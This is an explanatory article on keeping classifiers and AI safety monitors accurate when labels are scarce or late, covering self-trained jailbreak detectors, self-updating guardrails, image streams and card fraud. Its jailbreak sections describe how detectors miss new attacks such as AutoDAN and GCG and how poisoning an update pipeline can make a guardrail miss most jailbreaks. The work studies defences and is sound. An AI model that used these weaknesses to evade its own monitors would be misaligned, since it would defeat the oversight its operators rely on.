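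The steps also have to be small. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict gender from American school portraits taken between 1905 and 1935. It was 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised this only to 77%, while self-training on the intervening decades in order raised it to 84%.

Their main theorem limits how much damage one update can do:

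**new loss ≤ 2 / (1 − ρR) × old loss + α\* + sampling error**

Here ρ is the furthest any example has to move to turn the old batch into the new one, and 1/R is the margin. The loss counts mistakes and partly counts correct verdicts that fall inside the margin. α\* is the lowest loss any classifier of the same type could achieve on the new batch. The sampling error shrinks as the batch grows. If examples move by half the margin, the first factor is 4, so the loss can quadruple in one update. As the movement approaches the full margin, the bound grows without limit.

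The factor applies again at every update, so small errors can compound. Kumar and colleagues constructed a sequence of shifts in which the loss doubles every two updates, even with unlimited unlabelled data. A detector that started with a loss of 1% would reach 50% within 14 updates.

The jailbreak detector went through about 39 updates without anything like this happening. The theorem can't explain that, because its bound at least doubles with each update and becomes useless after a few. The benchmark was much easier than the worst case. Even in the final month, the fixed detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false-positive rate, so most self-labels would have been correct without any adaptation. The simulated jailbreaks also reuse each template about 40 times on average, so once the detector has labelled a few copies correctly, the rest are easy to label.

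New jailbreak techniques may also change traffic gradually in a way that doesn't help self-training. They tend to arrive as a growing share of traffic while the old techniques stay much the same. Kumar and colleagues tested this kind of change by mixing in more and more digits that were already rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Self-training through the successive mixtures reached 33.5% accuracy, against 33.0% for going straight to the final digits. When the digits themselves rotated gradually, it reached 87.9%. A new attack that starts out rare therefore gives self-training no particular advantage. For self-training to work, the attack's first examples have to look enough like older jailbreaks for the detector to catch most of them.

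### Fewer labels, rarer updates and harder cases

With only one week of initial labels, the detector starts out making more errors, which it passes on when it retrains on its own predictions. Piet and colleagues could not get the self-trained version down to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3% it still beat the fixed detector, but retraining on true labels did better at both rates in the table.

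Traffic changes more between updates when the detector is updated less often. With one week of initial labels and an update every two months, self-training caught 95.5% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false-positive rate, the same as no retraining. But with a full month of initial labels, monthly updates did as well as weekly ones on the last month of data, so having more initial labels seems to have mattered more than updating often.

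Piet and colleagues also tried to reduce computation by retraining only on the prompts the detector was least certain about. Using the most uncertain half lowered the catch rate from 99.8% to 97.8% at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly below the fixed detector's 98.0%. Using the most uncertain tenth lowered it to 96.8%. Uncertain prompts can be good ones to send to a human, who can correct the detector's mistakes, but self-training adds those mistakes to the training set. Kumar and colleagues did the opposite and discarded the least confident 10% of predictions at each step.

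Wrong labels may not be the whole explanation. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates a commercial guardrail, a monitor for chatbot traffic, with synthetic examples whose labels a language model has checked. Training only on examples that the old guardrail misclassified or classified with low confidence gave an F1, a score that combines precision and the catch rate, 8 to 9 points lower than training on a mixture with some easy examples. Hard cases alone give a distorted picture of the traffic even when their labels are good. Pinterest's monitor had a similar problem when engineers retrained it on its known errors.

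The last row of the table shows a version in which Piet and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained only a final classification layer. This version did slightly worse when retrained on self-labels than with no retraining, but caught 99.9% of jailbreaks when retrained on true labels. The layer could clearly learn the new jailbreaks, so the self-labels must have caused the worse result.

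### The labels that the result still depends on

Piet and colleagues report catch rates at fixed false-positive rates. Finding the threshold for a given false-positive rate requires prompts known to be harmless. A benchmark has true labels throughout, but an operator who stopped labelling after the first month has only that month's prompts. If the harmless prompts are spread evenly over the ten months, the first month has about 2,000, so the two highest-scoring ones would determine the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate. The operator would also have to keep the prompts used to set the threshold out of the training set, because detectors tend to give lower scores to harmless prompts they have trained on.

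Setting the threshold on recent prompts that the detector itself has cleared wouldn't help. Those prompts include none of the detector's false alarms, so the threshold would come out too low and the real false-positive rate too high. Stored prompts with trustworthy labels are better, but the operator has to keep harmful prompts out of them. In a test by Shire and Kim, the operator set the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts that were supposed to be harmless. When 1% of them were high-scoring harmful prompts, the detector missed more than 98% of harmful prompts at the new threshold.

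One in six prompts in the benchmark is also a jailbreak, a far higher share than most chatbots receive. If a detector with a 99.7% catch rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate labelled the whole collection, it would wrongly label about 20 harmless prompts as jailbreaks, alongside about 3,890 real ones. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the same detector would label 997 real jailbreaks and 999 harmless prompts as jailbreaks out of a million prompts, so about half of the prompts labelled as jailbreaks in the next training set would be harmless. A stricter threshold would remove some of those errors but would mislabel more real jailbreaks as harmless. Kumar and colleagues assume that the harmful share stays constant, which is also doubtful for attacks that come in waves.

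Piet and colleagues assume that the correct verdict on a given prompt never changes. If the operator adopted a stricter policy, self-training would keep reproducing the old one. The experiment shows that the detector can be updated without new labels, but checking that it still works requires true labels, as the table above did. An operator couldn't rely on agreement between detectors instead, because each new one would largely agree with the one before it, whether both were right or both were wrong.

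### What happens when attackers adapt

Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector. Malware writers do adapt, and self-training has worked less well against them. In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) re-examined DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updates itself with its own labels. After they removed sources of bias from the original tests, its performance quickly declined as wrong labels led to more wrong labels. Researchers call this self-poisoning, and it can happen without an attacker interfering in the training process.

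*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) uses a more careful method. Malware changes faster than harmless software, so a detector's confidence falls more on malware. ADAPT therefore sets separate confidence thresholds for "malware" and "harmless" verdicts, adjusts both every month, and retrains only on predictions that meet their threshold. It also trains on blends of pairs of examples, which makes the detector's confidence better match its accuracy.

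These are the miss rates for three of their comparisons:

| Collection and model | No retraining | Self-labels (ADAPT) | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2020 to 2021, neural network | 69.8% | 59.1% | 33.1% |
| Android, 2013 to 2018, neural network | 49.9% | 29.4% | 14.4% |
| Windows, 2020, decision trees | 1.23% | 0.61% | 0.61% |

On the Windows files, self-training worked as well as retraining on true labels, but the fixed detector already missed very little malware. On the Android apps, self-training helped, but the detector still missed about twice as much malware as one retrained on true labels. The jailbreak benchmark resembles the Windows case because its fixed detector also stayed accurate.

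Even these results used some later labels. Alam and colleagues chose ADAPT's settings for the Android collections by trying 200 combinations on six months of labelled data from after the initial training period. An operator with no new labels would have to guess those settings or carry them over from older data. *MORPH* (2024), which describes another self-training method for malware, reports that adding some human labels reduced the damage from wrong self-labels.

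### Using the chatbot's responses as labels

Piet and colleagues expected self-training to fail on attacks unlike anything in the training data, so they built a second detector that tests what a prompt does to a chatbot. They call it active monitoring, and it works in four steps:

1. Keep only the prompts whose responses a moderation classifier marks as harmful.
2. Use a language model to separate the reusable jailbreak text from the harmful request inside it.
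3. Insert ten other harmful requests into the jailbreak text, each concerning a different type of harm, and send the results to a small chatbot.
4. Classify the prompt as a jailbreak if the responses contain at least five types of harm.

The last step guards against a common error, in which the chatbot ignores the new requests and keeps answering the original one. All ten responses then contain the same type of harm.

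At a 1% false-positive rate, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the benchmark's jailbreaks that drew a harmful response, fewer than the self-trained detector. Piet and colleagues then tested both on two families of machine-generated attacks that were not in the benchmark, AutoDAN and GCG. Among the prompts that drew harmful responses, active monitoring caught 51% of the AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the GCG attacks, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%.

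Those misses would also have affected later updates. The self-trained detector caught 12% of the 1,200 GCG prompts, a count that includes prompts that drew no harmful response. If all 1,200 had arrived in one week, about 1,056 would have been added to the training set labeled harmless and 144 labeled as jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues did not run this experiment, but the next detector would probably have been even less likely to catch such attacks.

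Labels based on responses can break this loop because their errors have different causes from the detector's. Of the benchmark jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed, 57% drew a harmful response. Active monitoring could detect three quarters of those, or about 43% of all the misses. When Piet and colleagues ran active monitoring on everything the detector had cleared, the catch rate rose from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. The gain was small because the detector had missed few jailbreaks.

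The two detectors still depend partly on known attacks, since Piet and colleagues used well-known jailbreaks to choose the ten test requests. Active monitoring also can't find a jailbreak if the moderation classifier doesn't flag the harmful response. Where jailbreaks are rare, active monitoring's 1% false-positive rate is too high for fully automatic labelling. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could add confirmed examples to the training set.

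### Guardrails that update themselves

Several later systems get labels from outside the detector they update. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) checks both prompts and responses. When the prompt check misses a jailbreak that the response check catches, the system stores the prompt as a candidate for the next update. *Lattice* (2026) runs a second, general-purpose guardrail on unlabelled traffic and uses its verdicts as proxy labels. Ming and colleagues object that an attack that also evades the second guardrail will never be discovered.

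Other guardrails update when prompts look unusual. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed guardrail, LlamaGuard, blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts but only 12% to 50% when one of three unfamiliar jailbreak methods disguised them. Their own guardrail measures how far each prompt's internal representation is from those of its training prompts, and updates itself when the distance is large. This suits attacks with an unusual form. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, written in ordinary prose, the update was never triggered. The guardrail reached an F1 of only 18.8 out of 100, compared with 99.0 for Ming and colleagues' own system.

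Since April 2026, that system has updated a guardrail sold by the Chinese security company Sangfor. Each update begins when staff confirm that a new threat has got past the guardrail and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, and a new guardrail is trained on these and the sets kept from earlier rounds. The new guardrail goes into production only if, on labelled tests, its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. In its first two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats; the exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data. An update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the manual process.

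Automatic updates also give attackers a way to influence the next detector. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) showed that planted examples can corrupt a classifier that labels its own training data, even though the attacker controls none of the labels. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied a pipeline that turns newly caught jailbreaks into training data. It found that corrupting 1% of that data could make the updated classifier miss up to 96% of jailbreaks or flag nearly all harmless prompts of a chosen kind. Ming and colleagues say they keep the human confirmation step partly to make their system harder to poison. That step takes most of the roughly two hours of staff time that each new threat requires.

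## Image classifiers that learn from late labels

An operator who does not trust a monitor's own labels can wait for the true ones. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how this wait affects accuracy. Every case in their experiment gets a correct label after a fixed delay. The cases are photographs, which have little to do with safety, but because all of them are labelled, any loss of accuracy comes from the delay and not from missing or selectively chosen labels.

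### A stream of images and a later stream of labels

Each time step has three parts:

1. A batch of new images arrives (128 in most of the datasets), and the classifier predicts the class of each.
2. The labels arrive for the batch from d steps earlier.
3. The classifier trains on what it has, within a fixed compute budget. One unit of budget pays for one update on one batch.

The score is online accuracy, the share of images so far that the classifier got right when they arrived. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) scores delayed data streams the same way, and notes that re-evaluating a case while its label is pending might produce a better prediction. For most monitors that prediction would come too late, because the operator has already let the payment or the prompt through.

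The baseline method ignores images until their labels come. Each update uses the newest labelled batch and a random batch from a memory of about 524,000 labelled images. These are its final scores:

| Dataset and task | No delay | d = 10 | d = 50 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC: in which of 712 places was a photo taken? | 20.3% | 15.8% | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| CGLM: which of 10,788 landmarks is this? | 24.1% | 16.3% | 15.3% | 14.8% |
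| FMoW: what type of land does a satellite image show? | 63.0% | 60.5% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Yearbook: is a pupil in a school portrait male or female? | 97.0% | 92.0% | 76.5% | 63.0% |

Accuracy falls with every increase in delay. On the landmark images, most of the loss occurs within the first ten steps of delay, while on the satellite images, which change slowly, the loss is gradual.

The length of a step also varies widely between rows. Ten steps of Yearbook cover about three years. CLOC has 39 million photos from 2007 to 2014, so if they were spread evenly, ten steps would cover little more than two hours and 100 steps about a day. Places don't look different after two hours, yet accuracy fell by 4.5 points. A likely reason is that images of the same class arrive in bursts, which Csaba and colleagues mention as a complementary explanation. A classifier with immediate labels can do well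 by guessing the most common recent class, but a short delay prevents this. A monitor could have the same problem during an attack campaign, when many copies of one attack arrive within hours and labels that come a day later are too late for most of them.

The Yearbook score for d = 100 needs a different correction. The stream has only about 260 steps, and the classifier had no labels for the first 100, so it was guessing. If it was right half the time until then and 97% of the time afterwards, its score over the whole stream would be about 79%. Roughly half of the drop from 97% to 63% comes from having no labels at the start. By the end of the stream, the classifier was getting over 90% of new portraits right at every delay.

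Extra computing power did not reliably make up for late labels. On the landmarks, increasing the budget from 1 to 12 raised accuracy from 3.4% to 12.8% with a delay of 100 steps, and from 4.5% to 22.2% without delay. On CLOC with the same 100-step delay, accuracy stayed between 9.3% and 9.6% at every budget. More updates on old labels fit the classifier more closely to old data, which helps little if the new data are different.

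### Using new images before their labels arrive

The unlabelled images are more recent than any labelled ones, so Csaba and colleagues tried training on them with 12 methods of three kinds. Self-supervised learning trains the classifier to produce similar internal features for two altered copies of the same image. Pseudo-labelling, a form of self-training, trains the classifier on labels supplied by a slowly updated copy of itself. Test-time adaptation adjusts the classifier on unlabelled images just before it classifies more of them.

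Most methods for test-time adaptation minimise entropy, as *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026) points out. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is:

**entropy = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the classes**

A prediction of 60% "harmful" and 40% "harmless" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and one of 90% and 10% has 0.47 bits. Minimising entropy therefore pushes the classifier towards whichever verdict it already rates more likely. This helps if most of those verdicts are right, since the decision boundary then moves away from the new cases, but the entropy formula doesn't use the correct verdict.

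The table gives the accuracy of the best method of each kind with a delay of 100 steps.

| Dataset | Late labels only | Self-supervised | Pseudo-labels | Test-time adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 11.7% | 11.6% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| CGLM | 14.8% | 12.7% | 12.1% | 9.0% |
| FMoW | 55.6% | 53.6% | 53.9% | 43.8% |
| Yearbook | 63.0% | 65.3% | 64.6% | 66.8% |

Csaba and colleagues conclude that none of the methods beat simply training on the late labels. That holds for the three larger datasets at every delay they tried. On Yearbook, all three kinds of method did slightly better than the baseline at this delay, but the gain is hard to interpret because the classifier had no labels for over a third of the run.

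For self-supervised learning, the result depends on the compute budget. An update on unlabelled images takes about as much compute as one on labelled images, so under a fixed budget the self-supervised classifiers got half as much training on true labels. Csaba and colleagues also compared the methods on the first tenth of CLOC with the same number of updates for each, allowing the self-supervised one twice the compute. With five updates per step, the best self-supervised method reached 9.6% and the baseline 7.5%. This second comparison is probably more relevant to the operator of a small safety classifier, who is likely to be shorter of labels than of compute.

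Compute does not explain why test-time adaptation failed. On the satellite images, the budget allowed 16 updates per step and adaptation used only one, yet accuracy still fell from 60.5% to 48.5% with a delay of ten steps. The adaptation also changed only a temporary copy of the classifier, so it could not have harmed later training. Csaba and colleagues suspect that their setting breaks two assumptions behind these methods, namely that the model is already well trained and that there are plenty of unlabelled cases from a stable distribution. Their classifier was still learning, and each step supplied only one small batch from a stream whose distribution kept changing.

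More recent work fits this explanation. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) describes the usual form of test-time adaptation as starting from a finished model, with no access to the original training data. Adaptation can help a lot under those conditions. In one set of comparisons in *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), a frozen model averaged 47.5% accuracy on new kinds of images, and an entropy-minimising method called TENT raised this to 70.1%. Two methods that also received a few labels reached about 74%. These gains are over a frozen model, however, and an operator whose labels arrive late has the better option of training on them.

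*DT-GOL* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) is a stronger challenge to the view that unlabelled cases are not worth using during the delay. Its system for two-class data streams has a main learner, which trains only on true labels, and a temporary branch, which also learns from cases still waiting for labels. The system labels these cases for the branch by spreading known labels to nearby cases through dense regions of the data. These labels are soft, so a doubtful case might count as 70% positive rather than simply positive. Wang and colleagues report that the system significantly outperforms earlier methods, especially under concept drift.

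This is not evidence that entropy minimisation works, since the labels in the temporary branch start from verified cases and the main learner keeps using late labels. It does suggest that how a method uses unlabelled cases matters more than whether it uses them. Kuncheva and Sánchez found early signs of this in *Nearest Neighbour Classifiers for Streaming Data with Delayed Labelling* (2008), where they tested two closely related classifiers on 28 datasets and unlabelled data helped only one.

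### Training on old cases that resemble the new ones

Csaba and colleagues' own method, Importance Weighted Memory Sampling, uses the new images only to decide which old ones to train on. For each new image, it does the following:

1. Predict the image's class.
2. Find the stored images whose true label is that class.
3. Compare the new image's features with theirs, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers.
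4. Draw one stored image at random, with the more similar ones more likely to come up.
5. Train on the drawn image and its true label.

The drawn images replace the newest labelled batch, and the other half of each update is still a random batch from memory. Each image's features are saved when it first arrives, so the search takes very little compute. A wrong prediction in step 1 leads to a poorly chosen training example but never to a wrongly labelled one, which is an advantage over self-training.

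On the landmarks, the method recovered all of the accuracy lost to a delay of ten steps, and with a delay of 100 steps it reached 22.9% accuracy, against 14.8% for the baseline. The gains at 100 steps were smaller on satellite images, where it recovered 3.3 of the 7.4 points lost, and on CLOC, where it recovered 1.4 of 8.6. Many CLOC photos contain no clue to where they were taken. For a close-up of a flower, the method retrieves other close-ups of flowers, which may come from anywhere.

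Some of this improvement has little to do with delay. In a separate test on the landmarks with a delay of ten steps, the baseline scored 14.8%. Replacing the newest labelled batch with a second random batch raised the score to 18.4%, and replacing it with similar images raised it to 23.3%. Over 40% of the gain therefore came from no longer concentrating on the newest labels, which had encouraged the classifier to overfit to a period that was already past. On the satellite images with a delay of ten steps, the method scored 64.0%, while the baseline scored 63.0% without any delay, so the method must have done more than undo the delay. Csaba and colleagues do not report how the same sampling method performs with immediate labels, which would show how much of the loss from delay remains.

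### New cases without labelled relatives

The method has to fail when the memory contains no example that both resembles the new cases and has the right label, because it can only choose among older examples. In Yearbook, for example, many more male pupils had long hair or afros in the 1970s, and the classifier seems to have relied heavily on hairstyles. After training on the first half of the stream, the baseline and memory sampling classified 65% and 64% of the next eighth correctly, respectively. After training on labels from that eighth, they got 88% and 89%.

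A safety monitor could train on the wrong examples even when its memory contains a relevant one. Suppose a new jailbreak resembles a stored one that reviewers labelled harmful, but the monitor predicts that the new prompt is harmless. Step 2 then excludes the stored jailbreak because its label doesn't match the prediction, and step 4 draws the most similar harmless prompt instead. Training on harmless prompts that resemble the attack it just missed may make the monitor more likely to miss the next one.

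Skipping step 2 would avoid this, but in a test on the landmarks, choosing by similarity alone reduced accuracy from 23.5% to 15.7%, about the level of the baseline. A predicted class narrows the search much more among the landmarks' 10,000-plus classes than it would between two, so the step may be worth dropping in a two-class monitor, though nobody seems to have tested that. On Yearbook, the only two-class dataset of the four, memory sampling improved on the baseline by at most 1.6 points.

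The method also assumes that old verdicts are still correct. After a policy change, it would look up the most relevant old cases and train the monitor on verdicts that are now wrong.

### Detecting a change before the labels arrive

Operators can sometimes detect a change before they can correct for it. According to *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021), Zliobaite's analysis in *Change with Delayed Labeling* (2010) shows that early warning is possible only if the change affects P(x), the distribution of inputs. Pure concept drift leaves P(x) unchanged, so it gives no early warning.

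Unlabelled cases also can't help a classifier adapt to a change in the correct verdicts if P(x) carries no information about those verdicts. The Yearbook shift was easier to detect because long hair became more common among pupils overall. A test on the images could have raised an alarm within a few steps, but it could not have shown that the additional long-haired pupils were boys.

Pure concept drift can't be detected without labels, but it can eventually be detected with late ones. Suppose labels take 90 days to arrive, 20 arrive each day, and a test needs 200 labels that reflect the change. The operator would detect the change on about day 100, after 90 days of waiting and ten days of collecting evidence. If the 90-day delay came from waiting for an outcome, such as a disputed payment, and not from a backlog, doubling the number of reviewers would save five days.

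### How much delay must cost

Theorists measure the cost of delay through regret:

**regret = correct verdicts by the best fixed rule, chosen in hindsight − correct verdicts by the learner**

A learner with a regret of 100 has made 100 more mistakes than it would have by following the best single rule from the start. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that the effect of delay on regret depends on where the cases come from. In a stochastic setting, cases are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. In an adversarial setting, they can come in any sequence, including one designed to defeat the learner.

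Suppose that a learner with immediate labels has a regret of at most √n after n cases, and that labels now arrive 99 cases late. For the adversarial setting, Weinberger and Ordentlich proposed a simple solution in 2002. Run 100 copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy handles every hundredth case and has its previous label by the time its turn comes round again. After 10,000 cases, each copy has seen 100 and has a regret of at most √100 = 10. The total is at most 100 × 10 = 1,000, ten times the limit of √10,000 = 100 without delay. In general, if f(n) is the limit without delay and τ is the delay, the limit becomes

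**(τ + 1) × f(n / (τ + 1))**

In the stochastic setting, Joulani and colleagues prove that the delay adds a term of order τ to the bound but does not multiply it. Leaving out constants, the bound in the example is 100 + 99 = 199. *Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017) gives bounds of the same two orders, √(τn) and √n + τ, for gradient descent, a standard training method.

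| Limit on regret with a delay of 99 cases | After 10,000 cases | After 1,000,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Stochastic | 199 (2%) | 1,099 (0.11%) |
| Adversarial | 1,000 (10%) | 10,000 (1%) |

In the stochastic setting, the delay hurts the learner's performance only once, and the effect has almost vanished after a million cases. In the adversarial setting, it can hurt performance again every time the pattern changes. The worst sequence switches patterns every 100 cases, so the learner discovers each pattern only after it has ended. An attacker who drops each technique at about the time its first labels arrive would create a similar sequence, so the adversarial figure is the safer guide for a monitor with active opponents.

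These results are about choosing among fixed rules, and Csaba and colleagues object that most such theory doesn't apply to training large image classifiers. Low regret can also be a poor standard under drift. If the correct verdict on every case reversed halfway through 10,000 cases, the best fixed rule would be wrong 5,000 times, and a learner could match it with accuracy no better than random guessing.

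The adversarial bound of Joulani and colleagues also requires that the delay not depend on the learner's prediction. The image experiment meets this condition because every label arrives after d steps, but the condition fails for a monitor whenever reviewers label flagged cases first.

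## Card fraud, where alerts are labelled first

In the image experiment, every label arrived after the same delay. In card fraud, the delay depends on the monitor's decision. When the monitor flags a payment, an investigator phones the cardholder and labels it within days. When the monitor clears a payment, the bank usually learns of a fraud only if the cardholder notices and disputes it, which can take weeks. If nobody disputes the payment within a set period, the bank presumes that it was genuine. (A payment that the bank blocks outright never produces an outcome.)

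The operator therefore has a few recent labels for the most suspicious payments and many older labels for all payments. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) tested how best to train on both.

### One classifier for each set of labels

The simulation used 21.8 million European card payments from late 2013 and early 2014, and another 7.6 million from later in 2014. About one payment in 500 was fraudulent. A classifier ranks each day's payments (about 160,000 in the first dataset), investigators check the top 100, and the labels of all the others arrive seven days later. The classifier is retrained every day.

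The classifiers are random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The table shows the precision of the 100 daily alerts.

| Labels used for training | 2013 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts from the last 7 days | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| All payments from the 16 days before that | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Both sets pooled, one classifier | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Both sets, separate classifiers | 69.7% | 65.7% |

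The last version trains one forest on the 700 alerts and another on the roughly 2.5 million older payments, then averages their fraud probabilities for each new payment. It uses the same two kinds of label as the pooled version, but its precision is 10 to 13 points higher. In a second test, which used a separate forest for each day of older payments, the gain was 12 to 13 points.

Precision is a poor guide to the miss rate here. The 2013 data contain about 304 frauds a day, so 100 alerts a day with a precision of 69.7% catch about 70 of them and miss 77%. The pooled version misses 81%. Even a perfect classifier would miss two thirds, because investigators can check only 100 payments a day.

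### Why pooling wasted the alerts

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues suggest that the older payments outweigh the alerts when a single classifier trains on both. The way they balanced the training data makes this worse, because each tree in the pooled forest trains on all the frauds, about 5,300, and an equal number of genuine payments drawn at random from 2.5 million. Only about 300 of the 2.5 million are recent false alarms, so a tree gets fewer than one of them on average, even though false alarms are the most important genuine payments to train on. The separate alert forest trains on all 300.

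Alerts are more recent than the other labels and more closely resemble the payments that are candidates for the top 100. A later paper, *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017), helps show which matters more. It repeated the comparison on 54.8 million payments from 2014 and 2015, and added a classifier that no bank could have, trained on the true labels of every payment from the past week.

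| Labels used for training | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and older payments, separate classifiers | 77% | 0.94 |
| Alerts only | 73% | 0.87 |
| All payments from the past week, without delay | 63% | 0.96 |
| Alerts and older payments, pooled | 61% | 0.91 |
| Older payments only | 57% | 0.94 |

Removing the delay raised precision from 57% to 63%, but training only on alerts raised it to 73%. The training data's similarity to the riskiest payments therefore seems to matter more than its recency. However, the alert classifier has the lowest AUC in the table. It is the worst at ranking payments in general because most of them are very different from the alerts it was trained on.

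A longer delay did little harm when the alert classifier had more alerts to learn from. When the delay rose from seven days to 15 and the classifier learned from 30 days of alerts instead of 15, 38% of checked cards were fraudulent, compared with 37% before. Weighting the two classifiers equally was also close to the best choice. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues picked the best weight for each day in hindsight, the alert classifier's weight averaged 0.52 and precision barely improved.

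Weighting each label by one over the chance of obtaining it can correct a measured miss rate, but with a similar weighting the alert classifier's precision fell from 73% to 68% on the 2014–2015 data and from 73% to 59% on the 2013 data. The riskiest payments are the most likely to be checked, so they get the smallest weights, even though they are the ones the classifier has to rank correctly. Payments far down the ranking are never checked, so weighting can't represent them. Some of the drop may come from the weighted version's different kind of random forest, for which the paper gives no unweighted result. Weighting did help in a control test where the labelled payments were a random selection of those above €500.

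These simulations probably favour the alert classifier, because the historical data include later frauds on cards that a bank would have blocked as soon as it confirmed the first fraud. The researchers removed the card number from the classifier's inputs but kept features such as the cardholder's average spending, so a classifier trained on yesterday's confirmed fraud may get credit for catching today's fraud on the same card.

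The evidence that separate classifiers adapt faster to drift is mixed. In three tests in 2015, the researchers created a sudden change by joining a month of 2013 data to a month of 2014 data. Separate classifiers had higher precision than the pooled one before and after the change in every test. After the change, their lead grew from 3 points to 20 in one test, stayed at 13 in another, and shrank from 27 to 14 in the third.

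In both versions, the monitor's output still determines which recent payments are labelled. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues rejected active labelling because investigators who can check only a few payments would ignore requests to check ones that are probably genuine. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) keeps the two classifiers but uses active labelling to provide labels for the alert classifier.

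### A fraud wave that seems to fade

These experiments assume that every label arrives by a fixed day, but labels from real disputes can arrive later. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes fraud models at the payment company Ant International, where chargebacks, the refunds that banks force after a dispute, can arrive months after the payment. If the bank labels a fraudulent payment as genuine before the chargeback arrives, the payment enters the training set with the wrong label. *Generalized Delayed Feedback Model* (2022) calls such cases "fake negatives".

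Suppose 20% of disputes arrive by the end of the week of the payment, 50% by the end of the next week, and 80%, 95% and 100% by the end of each of the three weeks after that. A new fraud scheme starts in week 3 and keeps growing. At the end of week 6, the operator counts the disputes received so far and treats every other cleared payment as genuine.

| Week of payment | Frauds the monitor cleared | Disputed by the end of week 6 |
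|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 400 | 380 |
| 4 | 500 | 400 |
| 5 | 600 | 300 |
| 6 | 700 | 140 |

The wave has grown every week, although the last column appears to show it peaking in week 4 and then falling below its normal level.

The monitor also appears to have improved. If investigators confirm 100 frauds a week among the alerts, the true miss rate rises from 200 / 300 = 67% in week 1 to 700 / 800 = 88% in week 6, but the operator calculates 140 / 240 = 58% for week 6.

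Retraining on these labels would make matters worse. Of the 2,200 frauds the monitor cleared in weeks 3 to 6, 980 are labelled genuine in the training set. These errors are concentrated in the newest weeks, when the new scheme is most common. If the scheme's payments have a recognisable pattern, a classifier trained on week 6 would learn that only about one in five such payments is fraudulent, when all of them are.

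Leaving out the unresolved payments would make fraud look far too common, whereas presuming them genuine makes it look too rare. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that when the arrival of labels depends on neither the model nor the label, delay merely makes an estimate out of date. Here it depends on both, because alerts are labelled quickly and, among cleared payments, only frauds are disputed. Every cleared payment that is resolved early is therefore a fraud.

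Waiting avoids both errors. *SR-Fraud* (2026), a system that combines a language model with explicit fraud rules, adds and retires rules based only on outcomes that have had time to mature. In the example, however, an operator who waited for all disputes could learn only from weeks 1 and 2, before the new scheme started.

Delayed labels are less of a problem if the model needs few of them. Han and colleagues first trained a model on millions of unlabelled payment histories. For one digital-wallet business, that model then did better with 76 confirmed frauds than a model without this pretraining did with 732. Pretraining therefore helps a business with few confirmed frauds, but the business must still wait to learn which of last week's payments were fraudulent.

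### Modelling the time to a dispute

Advertisers have the same problem with purchases. A person who clicked on an advertisement an hour ago and has bought nothing may still buy something next week. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) proposed training two models together, one to predict whether a purchase will happen and one to predict how long after the click it will happen.

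For card fraud, let p be the probability that a payment is a fraud that the cardholder will eventually dispute. If the delay follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/λ days, then

**probability of no dispute after e days = (1 − p) + p × exp(−λe)**

The first term covers payments that nobody will ever dispute, and the second covers frauds whose disputes have not arrived yet. For a payment disputed after d days, the corresponding term is p × λ × exp(−λd). Training fits p and λ as functions of each payment's features to maximise the probability of the whole record, including the payments with no dispute so far.

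For a payment made a moment ago, e is zero and the formula gives 1 whatever the value of p, so the payment has no effect on training. The longer it goes without a dispute, the more it counts as evidence of a genuine payment. The probability that an undisputed payment will still turn out to be a fraud is

**p × exp(−λe) ÷ [(1 − p) + p × exp(−λe)]**

If a suspicious payment has p = 50% and an average delay of 20 days, the probability that it is fraud falls to 44% after five days without a dispute, 27% after 20 days and 5% after 60 days. A fixed cut-off would label it genuine after only seven days.

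The same reasoning can correct the apparent decline in the fraud wave. If 20% of disputes usually arrive in the first week, the operator can estimate week 6's frauds from its 140 disputes as 140 / 0.2 = 700, which is the true number. But if a holiday delays reports so that only 10% arrive in the first week, the operator will see 70 disputes and estimate 350 frauds, because early counts look the same whether reporting is slower or there is less fraud.

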